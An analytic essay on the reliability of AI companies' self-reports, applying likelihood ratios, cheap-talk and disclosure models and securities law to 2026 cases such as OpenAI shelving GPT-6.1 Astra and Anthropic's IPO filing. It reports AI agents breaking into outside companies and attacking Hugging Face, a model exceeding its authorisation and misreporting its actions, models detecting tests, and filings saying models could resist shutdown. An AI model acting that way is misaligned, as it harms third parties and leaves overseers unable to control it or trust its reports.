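# The reliability of what AI companies and their staff report about themselves

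## Who reports on AI companies from inside, and what makes a report informative

A self-report is a statement by an AI company or a member of its staff about the company's models, conduct or risks. Most of what the public knows about unreleased AI models, accidents inside the companies and the speed of their research comes from self-reports, because the companies hold the models and records and employ the researchers. The Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

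On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some internal tests, Astra had also given inaccurate accounts of its own actions. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the model at will, repeat those tests or see how far below the bar it fell. Jain's explanation may be complete, but outsiders cannot rule out that the failures were worse than Jain described, or that the model also cost too much to run.

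A claim of this kind is unverifiable in the sense that its audience cannot check it with their current access, though someone else may be able to, or the same audience may be able to later. This gap harms policy because, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out, policymakers need to know how companies use their models internally before they can form sound recommendations.

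### The reporters

People who report from inside AI companies vary greatly in their access (what they could observe) and their incentives (what they stand to gain or lose by speaking or by being believed).

The company has the widest access, because it holds the models, the test results and the logs, but it knows only what somebody has looked up. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) recount in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies only when it reviewed its records months later. The company's incentives are largely commercial. Developers have reason to present their systems favourably and to disclose selectively. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in model cards, the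 fact sheets developers publish about their models. By late November 2026 Anthropic also had its share price to consider. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relayed that its shares slipped below their initial offering price in premarket trading on the day that a press report carried insiders' warnings about its unreleased models. Nothing shows that the press report caused the fall.

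Executives see the whole company's forecasts and internal analyses and have a large say in what it publishes. But they have their own shareholdings and reputations to protect, and information has usually passed through several people before it reaches them. Employees of several AI companies complained to Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026).

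A researcher who trains or tests a model sees it more closely than any executive does, but may know little about other teams' work. Current staff who speak out can lose their jobs, shares they have yet to receive, and their colleagues' good opinion. Connor Leahy of the lobbying group ControlAI said in a New York Times article, republished by The Irish Times, that people had long kept quiet in public because they feared looking too alarmist. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that the companies were gambling with people's lives, one colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying."

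Former staff such as Coxon no longer have a job at the company to lose. But their knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave, and they may still have friends at the company, own shares in it, or be bound by a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a present or former employer.

Anonymous press sources may belong to any of these groups. More than two dozen people told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Anonymous sources face consequences only if they are identified, but readers can't tell whether they ran the tests or just heard about them. Mills describes the sources as familiar with the internal debates, which could be true in either case.

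Invited evaluators come from outside the company. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's list of what it saw: test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR accepts no payment for such work, but companies have given it access and tokens (units of model use), as METR's *Featured Research* discloses. It therefore depends on companies to invite it back. Anthropic also had the right to remove material from the report before publication. The industry has since begun to discuss embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee.

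### The likelihood ratio

A report is informative to the extent that the speaker would have been less likely to make it if the facts had been different. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the report if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A report with a ratio of 1 leaves a listener as uncertain as before.

Suppose one new model in five is unsafe, so that 1,000 models include 800 safe ones and 200 unsafe ones. If a company says "we found no serious risk" about 95% of its safe models and 80% of its unsafe ones, it says this about 920 models, of which 760 are safe and 160 are unsafe. A reader who hears the statement should therefore put the probability that the model is unsafe at 160/920, or about 17%. This is only slightly below the initial 20%, so the reader has learned almost nothing.

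If the company instead makes the statement about only 20% of unsafe models, it still reassures the public about 760 safe models but only 40 unsafe ones. The probability that a model is unsafe, given the statement, falls to 40/800, or 5%.

The same result comes out of the ratios directly. For the hypothesis that the model is safe, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, about 1.19, when the company reassures the public about most unsafe models, and 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, when it seldom does. The rule for combining a ratio with a prior opinion is

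odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The odds of safety start at 4 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 1.19 raises them to about 4.8 to 1, and a ratio of 4.75 raises them to 19 to 1.

The company says the same thing in both cases, but its statement has different value as evidence because the company's habits differ. Nobody has measured these percentages for any real AI company. When two readers disagree about how much to trust a reassurance from OpenAI or Anthropic, they are often implicitly disagreeing about how frequently the company would give the same reassurance about a bad model.

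A company's bad news can be informative even if its reassurances carry almost no information. If a company reassures the public about 80% of its 200 unsafe models and 95% of its 800 safe ones, it gives no reassurance about 40 of each. The probability that a model is unsafe therefore rises from 20% to 50% when the company gives no reassurance about it. This is one reason to take OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.1 Astra more seriously than a reassurance from the same company.

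### How a report fails

*How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* builds on the evidence scholar David Schum's distinction between testimony and the event it describes. For example, someone's claim that a model is safe is distinct from whether the model is safe. The claim can be wrong because the speaker lacks access to the facts, is insincere, or is sincere but mistaken.

Even insiders often lack access to relevant information. METR's interviews at Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases the company withheld relevant information. An engineer who vouches for a model that another team tested may be honest but is passing on secondhand information.

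Most readers probably suspect insincerity first, and it is hard to prove from outside. In August 2026 Anthropic issued a risk report, a developer's published argument about how dangerous its models are. METR reviewed both the public version and a fuller private one, and concluded that the public version "overall understates" how much the company's research was speeding up, according to KSL. METR's finding doesn't show whether someone at Anthropic wanted the company to look slower than it was, or whether the staff who wrote the report were guarding trade secrets or believed what they wrote.

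Insiders can be wrong about their own work even when they have no motive to mislead. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The employees had full access to their own working days and no obvious reason to deceive their colleagues.

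All of these failures affect the likelihood ratio. Suppose again that a model is unsafe. A warning reaches the public only if the company's testers were in a position to see the danger, they interpreted it correctly, and the company then disclosed it. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, all three succeed about 73% of the time. Suppose the company issues its usual reassurance in the other 27% of cases. With the same starting figures as before, the probability that a model is unsafe after a reassurance is about 7%, slightly above the 5% in the favourable example. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, derived general expressions for chains in which one uncertain step depends on another, as they arise in court trials.

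The calculation also shows that a reader gains little from knowing only whether a company is honest. An honest company whose tests catch one danger in five will reassure the public about 80% of its unsafe models, and so will a company with perfect tests that discloses only one in five of the dangers it finds. The two companies' reassurances deserve the same weight, although bad tests and dishonesty need different remedies.

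### Degrees of checking

Few claims can never be checked by anyone. In 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The work relied on a research version of Claude that the company had not released, as Mills notes. Mathematicians with the right training can check the proof without using the model, but only insiders can say how much the model contributed and how many failed attempts came first.

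Internal measurements are harder to check. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave scores for how well the company's successive models predict the next token, or fragment of text, in data kept out of their training. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models have gone below 0.8. The test data is a snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. They can still ask whether the figures are consistent with each other. The researcher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, though thezvi doubts it. Another worry is that OpenAI changed how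 it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected the scores for the change.

Sometimes a company's reports can be checked against a source it does not control. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's three break-ins, but less true of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face, which had its own logs, disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

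An invited evaluator can check things the public cannot, so the public has to decide how far to trust the evaluator. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for such outside work. At the lower levels auditors take much of the company's information on trust, while at the highest they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

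### The sceptical argument

The argument for ignoring self-reports altogether is that they are worthless, because the audience cannot check them and the speaker would say the same thing whether or not it was true.

A report can be informative even if nobody checks it. In the worked example, the company's unchecked reassurance lowered the probability of an unsafe model from 20% to 5%, because the company seldom gave it for unsafe models. Public debate tends to focus on the difficulty of checking. Freedman and Hadfield, who want licensed outside verifiers, stress that the public cannot know what companies leave unsaid. This is a fair argument for having verifiers, but the sceptical argument about reports depends mainly on its second premise, that the speaker would say the same thing whether or not it were true. If the premise holds, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the report adds nothing,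 even when the audience can find out the facts by other means.

Taken strictly, the premise requires a company to offer its reassurance just as often for unsafe models as for safe ones, which can be checked against the record. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, so it does not declare every model fit for release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi began as a sceptic about such documents but changed his mind because the August 2026 report contained alarming information that Anthropic had no need to disclose. His new view depended on the company not silently omitting the worst of it. A sceptic can reply that alarming admissions also serve a company by advertising how powerful its models are and how scrupulous its staff are, so the company might make them whatever the facts. That may be true of some statements and not others, so the sceptic has to argue it claim by claim, based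 on what the speaker would have lost by saying something else.

The possibility of checking also affects what people are willing to say. If a company expects evaluators, a hacked firm's logs or the eventual release of a model to expose a false statement, it has a reason not to make that statement, even if no reader can test it today.

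## When a company's own claims can be believed

Whether a company would make the same claim regardless of the facts depends on what it gains from being believed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents a simple economic model of this problem, in which a sender knows something the receiver doesn't and can send any message without penalty.

### Cheap talk

A statement is cheap talk if nobody can check it and it is no harder or riskier for the speaker to make when it is false than when it is true. A company's remark that an unreleased model is safe is close to cheap talk.

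Suppose a model's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with 1 the safest. The company knows the number. The public knows only that all values are equally likely, so its best initial guess is 0.5. After the company speaks, the public revises its guess to get as close to the truth as it can. The company wants the revised guess to be 0.1 above the truth, and this gap is called the company's bias.

The company cannot credibly report the number. If the public took reports at face value, a company whose model stood at 0.5 would report 0.6. Once the public learned to subtract 0.1, the company would start adding 0.2, and the figures would soon be meaningless.

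Vaguer language can survive. Suppose the company says "unsafe" about models below some boundary *a* and "safe" about models above it. On hearing "unsafe", the public guesses the middle of the lower range, *a*/2. On hearing "safe", it guesses the middle of the upper range, (1 + *a*)/2. The two words keep their meaning only if a company exactly on the boundary has no reason to prefer one to the other. Its preferred guess, *a* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

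*a* + 0.1 = ½ × [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2]

The solution is *a* = 0.3. The public guesses 0.15 when it hears "unsafe" and 0.65 when it hears "safe". A company at 0.3 wants the public to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses.

"Safe" therefore covers everything from 0.3 to 1. A company with an excellent model, at 0.95, cannot set itself apart, because companies a little further down, such as one at 0.8, would copy any words it chose. Adding a third message such as "very safe" would not work either, because in this model each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.4, and three such ranges do not fit on a scale of length 1.

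A bias of 0.02 would allow five messages. With only two messages, the boundary between them is 0.5 minus twice the bias, so it falls as the bias grows. With a bias of 0.2, the company admits to a problem only in the worst tenth of cases. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the boundary reaches zero and the company calls every model safe, so the public learns nothing.

Even two crude words can be useful. At a bias of 0.1, they reduce the average squared error of the public's guess by 63%. The bad word moves the guess more, lowering it by 0.35, while "safe" raises it by only 0.15.

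The company doesn't benefit from being vague, because the public allows for the bias and on average isn't fooled. A company with an excellent model also doesn't get the credit it deserves. Before it knows its own test results, a company would therefore prefer to be able to make claims that people can believe. This is one reason a developer might support a law that punishes its own false statements.

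The model assumes that the public knows the size of the bias, but in practice people disagree about it. A reader who thinks Anthropic's bias is small and one who thinks it is above 0.25 can read the same sentence, reason correctly, and form different beliefs.

### Penalties for false statements

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a sender whose penalty for lying grows as the claim gets further from the truth. This falls between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and models in which a sender can withhold facts but cannot lie. Kartik's senders still exaggerate, but over the lower part of the scale, senders with different facts make different claims, so a reader who knows the pattern can work out the truth. Near the top, they run out of stronger claims and all make the strongest one.

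A company has an incentive to tell a single lie with a fixed penalty if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

Anthropic exposed itself to a large penalty of this kind when it sold shares to the public. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. It published the filing in October and listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026).

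Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of those shares can sue if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they can recover losses up to the offering price. Even a 1% chance of repaying a tenth of $81.3 billion would have an expected cost of about $81 million.

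SEC staff also question companies before they list, and may ask them to substantiate claims about their business, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains. EIN Presswire's *SEC Comment Letter Trend* counted at least 92 staff comments on AI disclosures, sent to 56 companies from 2021 onwards. The staff wanted companies to have a reasonable basis for their claims about AI and not to exaggerate its role.

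This makes the filing better evidence of Anthropic's revenue and debts than a blog post. For example, Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and the first public version, then disclosed obligations of $895.4 billion in November. National Law Review cautions that companies make some of these changes for reasons other than an SEC request.

The threat of a lawsuit does much less to make the filing's warnings about AI believable. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called this an unusual disclosure and said he had not seen one like it before (Asianet Newsable's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Says SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI*). Investors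 sue over risks that a company left out, but seldom over listed risks that never came about. A careful lawyer would include human extinction whether the company put the chance at one in ten or one in ten thousand. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* drafted a mock risk factor that offered investors no guarantee that the products would not bring about the collapse of civilisation, a statement that would be true of any product.

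The State of AI, a newsletter, argued that the filing turned Anthropic's talk of existential risk from something it could say at little risk into a legal representation. The newsletter is right about the liability, but that liability gives companies a reason to include warnings, so the presence of one is weak evidence. The law has more force when a company writes that something "could" happen after it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for describing a security problem as hypothetical when the company had already found it.

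California can penalize AI developers for false or misleading statements about the dangers of their models. Under SB 53, enacted in September 2025, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations may not make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

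The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who gives an absurd reassurance is not protected, even if they believe it. But the exemption may well protect a company that ran poor tests and believed the results, particularly if its competitors' tests were just as poor.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Amendments cut that maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption, according to an analysis prepared for the California Assembly. Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, or about $1 million every 12 minutes. A company that weighed only the fine would have almost no reason to tell the truth, but the damage to its reputation from a public case could be much greater. Large developers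 also have to consider their own records, because the law requires them to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years.

The wording covers exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance. A developer that invented a catastrophic risk to advertise its model's power would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk.

### Reputation

A company whose lie is later exposed also becomes less persuasive. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a receiver who hears repeatedly from the same sender without knowing whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. An enemy has good reason to tell the truth about small matters, because each confirmed statement makes the next one easier to believe. It lies when the stakes are high enough to justify losing the credibility it has built.

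Suppose half of all companies are trustworthy and always accurate, and the other half tell the truth about minor matters 80% of the time. If outsiders check five of a company's statements about minor matters and find them all accurate, the probability that the company is trustworthy rises from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.8⁵), or about 75%. But if the untrustworthy companies are patient enough to tell the truth about every minor matter, the probability stays at 50%. A good record on release dates and test scores is therefore weak evidence about how a company would describe a discovery that threatened its main product.

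A company's reputation also makes a claim more believable only if events could contradict the claim. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He gave no threshold or date, and Anthropic decides when it is confident. It's hard to imagine an event that would prove the promise broken, so for now it is almost no evidence of what the company will do. A pledge to delay any model that failed a named test would have put Anthropic's reputation at much greater risk.

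### Statements against interest and costly acts

A statement against interest harms the speaker if people believe it. Under Rule 804(b)(3) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may hear such a statement secondhand when the person who made it cannot testify. The statement must have been so contrary to that person's financial or legal interests at the time that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it to be true. In criminal cases, a statement that exposed the speaker to prosecution also needs corroboration.

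The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found cocaine in a man's car, and he admitted his own part but said the drugs belonged to someone else. The court held that the rule covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker, since someone who admits a crime may still shift the blame.

Company documents can be divided in the same way. Wang and Soni (2026) reviewed Anthropic's draft prospectus for *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*. In the prospectus, Anthropic compared AI's potential to that of electricity, a claim that carries no risk for a company selling AI. It also wrote that models may notice when the company is testing them, and that this is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This admission weakens the company's safety assurances, and a plaintiff could quote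 it. Moran notes that advocacy groups are already suing Anthropic, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The admission therefore deserves more weight than the comparison with electricity.

A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice nobody would make unless they believed what the act implies. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent candidate. If the model had been fit for release, OpenAI would have had an obvious reason to sell it.

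A company's decision to shelve a model is stronger evidence of a serious safety fault if the company rarely shelves models for other reasons, such as running costs or a disappointing lead over competitors. Suppose a company shelves 60% of models with a serious safety fault and 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is then 12, and the decision raises the probability of a serious fault from 20% to 75%. If the company shelves 20% of the others, the ratio is only 3 and the probability rises to 43%.

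OpenAI may have given up less than it seems. It lost one version, not the whole product line, and a month later, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi was already waiting for 6.2 Astra. The company had also spent the summer explaining how its agents came to attack Hugging Face, so a show of restraint may have been worth something to it. But OpenAI could have kept quiet about the reason or blamed a technical delay. Instead, it both gave up the version and announced, against its own interest, that its model had disregarded limits and given false accounts of its actions.

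The decision is evidence that OpenAI found a fault serious enough to act on. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI described the fault fully, because the delay would have hurt the company whichever explanation it gave.

A company gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down. If it would stop only if its competitors stopped too, it gives up nothing until they agree, and a general halt might suit whichever company is ahead. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause as it prepared to go public. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his September essay on pacing development.

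### Are warnings marketing?

Many critics think AI companies' warnings about their own products serve the companies' interests, even though the warnings look like statements against interest because few manufacturers advertise that their products could be deadly. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had made a similar charge against large AI companies in 2023.

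Others have in mind sales rather than regulation. The State of AI describes existential risk as an unusually cheap subject for Anthropic for five years, one that set it apart from its competitors as the safety-conscious developer. The argument has four steps:

1. Warnings bring the company more than they cost it, because they advertise the power of its models or encourage rules that burden its rivals.
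2. The company knows this.
3. It would therefore issue the warnings whether or not it believed them.
4. The warnings are therefore no evidence of danger.

The evidence on the first step is mixed. The listing suggests that warnings do not frighten investors much. Anthropic published 93 pages of risk factors and still sold its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78. Amodei and his six co-founders hold stakes worth nearly $150 billion at that price, by The Korea Times' figures. But nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without the warnings, so the sale shows only that the cost was bearable.

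The usual reply is that warnings invite regulation and drive customers away. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reported that New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, cited safety concerns when he urged Anthropic to delay its listing, although the city's pension funds had only $7 million at stake.

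Government action has hurt Anthropic. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. In June the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two of them, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). These losses are poor evidence of how much the company's warnings have hurt it. The quarrel with the Pentagon, for instance, came after Anthropic refused to let its tools be used in some offensive operations.

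Anthropic supported SB 53, which places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. That includes Anthropic and excludes nearly every start-up, which counts against the charge of regulatory capture, at least if the charge is that the company wanted to crush small competitors. Sacks could answer that the thresholds may change, because a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year. He could also point out that the law requires safety frameworks of a kind that major developers had already published voluntarily, so compliance costs Anthropic less than it costs a large rival with weaker practices.

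The third step is the weakest. A warning can be profitable and still depend on the facts. Suppose warnings sell so well that a company issues them for 60% of its harmless models and 90% of its dangerous ones. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so it raises a 20% probability of danger to 27%. This is a small increase, but the critics' argument holds only if there is none.

If warnings benefited a company whether or not they were true, other developers should also want to issue them. But by Wang and Soni's count, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave about 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus to risk factors, while Anthropic gave them roughly 80 of the 261 pages in its draft. Page counts are a crude measure, and a critic can reply that being the safety-conscious company is valuable only while no other company is seen that way.

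Comparing what the same company says to different audiences is more telling. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* recalled that Amodei said in September that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. thezvi found only brief mentions of existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus, and thought the company was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. If the warnings were mainly meant to advertise to investors, the prospectus should have contained the strongest warnings, because it was written for investors. This doesn't count against Sacks's version of the marketing argument, because he thinks the warnings are aimed at legislators.

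Even if critics could establish the third step, the fourth would show only that a reader should ignore the warnings, not that the models are harmless. To judge whether they are harmless, the reader would need evidence from another source, such as the logs of a company that an AI system had attacked.

### A claim with two audiences

Some claims please one audience and alarm another, which makes it hard to tell which way the speaker is biased. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is a level on a six-step scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, it means that the AI can do most of a task from start to finish, given a general instruction, while a human supervises. At the level below, "collaborates", the AI does large pieces of work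 under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, and none had reached the top level, at which no human takes part.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes Anthropic's method. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the bottom. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude assigned the levels of AI contribution.

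Anthropic's claim that Claude drives over 25% of its research and development is good news for investors, but it may also give regulators a reason to intervene. Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as presenting AI that speeds up its own development as central to the business, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Boston 25 News quotes a passage in which Anthropic told investors that AI-driven research could outrun its ability "to evaluate and safeguard new models". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the announcement came days after Amodei called for a slowdown and President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax".

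*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons, 1989) describes how a company can be believable in public when it would not be in private. Suppose Anthropic would like investors to believe a figure 0.3 above the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, and regulators to believe one 0.3 below it. In private it could tell neither of them anything believable, because both biases exceed the cheap-talk model's limit of 0.25. A public statement reaches both audiences, so if the company cares about them equally, the biases cancel and it does best by telling the truth.

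The balance is easily upset. If Anthropic gives investors two-thirds of the weight, perhaps because a share sale is two months away, its overall bias is 0.1 and it can credibly send only two messages. If it gives them eleven-twelfths, the bias is 0.25 and the figure conveys nothing. Outsiders do not know the weights, but a reader who thinks Anthropic was trying to attract investors should suspect that 26% is too high, and one who thinks it was trying to reassure regulators should suspect that it is too low.

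The method could produce a figure that is too high or too low. Suppose Claude led 18% of the work and collaborated on another 72%. If the grader mistakenly counted one in nine of the collaborative tasks as led by Claude, the result would be 26%. Anthropic acknowledged that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

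A share of tasks is also different from a share of the progress. METR examined the company that autumn and, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary in ETV Bharat, concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is compatible with the 26% if Claude mostly leads the less important work. Investors and regulators would want to know whether it does.

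The best reason to take the figure seriously is that others may be able to check it. Anthropic said it would keep publishing the measurements and bring in embedded evaluators, who could draw their own sample of tasks and have people grade it. If Anthropic expected these checks when it chose its number, a large exaggeration would have been too risky with either audience.

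## What a company leaves out of true reports

A company can also mislead people through selective disclosure, which means publishing true information while withholding the part that would change the audience's conclusion. The law on false statements covers only some of this. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that part of the main federal rule against securities fraud lets investors sue over half-truths but not over pure omissions. In the court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he says nothing.

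A true report can be much weaker evidence if the company has left out other results. Suppose a safe model passes any given safety test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 50% of the time, with each test independent of the others. A company announces that its model passed four tests. If it ran only those four, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is (0.9/0.5)⁴, or about 10.5. But suppose it ran eight and published four that the model passed. Nearly all safe models would pass at least four of eight, but so would 64% of unsafe ones, so the ratio is only about 1.6. If one model in five is unsafe, the announcement lowers the probability that this one is unsafe from 20% to about 2% if the company ran four tests, but only to about 14% if it ran eight. The published results are the same in both cases, so readers need to know how many tests the company ran.

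### Why silence should be bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that a company gains nothing by withholding evidence if its audience draws the right conclusion from silence.

Suppose models come in five equally common grades, from 1 (the most dangerous) to 5 (the safest). Each company has proof of its model's grade and can publish it or say nothing. If every company said nothing, the public would guess 3 for all of them. Companies with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by publishing. Once they did, only companies with a 1, 2 or 3 would remain silent, and the public would lower its guess for them to 2. Companies with a 3 would then publish, which would lower the guess to 1.5, and companies with a 2 would publish as well. Only companies with a 1 would have no reason to publish, so the public would know that any silent company had a 1. Economists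 call this unravelling.

Nobody would need to force AI companies to disclose anything if readers could treat each missing test result as the worst possible result. That inference assumes that the public knows the company has evidence, that publishing it costs nothing, that the evidence cannot mislead, and that readers are suspicious enough.

It also assumes that everyone agrees which results are bad, which is doubtful for claims about how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does much worse on real research tasks than forecasts imply. He wrote that he used little from Anthropic because it had not released data as detailed and as good as OpenAI's. A reader who wanted to assume the worst about Anthropic would not know whether the worst was that its models were disappointing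 or that they were alarmingly useful.

### Companies that have not looked

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that the public knows the company has evidence. A company that says nothing may have bad news or no news, and the public cannot tell which.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a company has evidence of its own quality half the time. Call the public's guess about a silent company *t*. A company with evidence publishes only if its quality is above *t*. The silent companies are therefore those without evidence, whose quality averages 0.5, and those with evidence of a quality below *t*, whose quality averages *t*/2. The guess is correct if it equals the average over both groups:

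*t* = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5*t* × *t*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5*t*)

The solution is about 0.41. If the company has evidence with probability *p*, the general solution is *t* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)), which gives 0.24 when *p* is 90%. When *p* reaches 100%, *t* falls to zero and unravelling is complete.

For 1,000 companies, the model gives these figures:

| Chance that a company has evidence | Publishes above | Have no evidence | Hide evidence | Publish | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
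|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 500 | 207 | 293 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 100 | 216 | 684 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10 | 90 | 900 | 90% |

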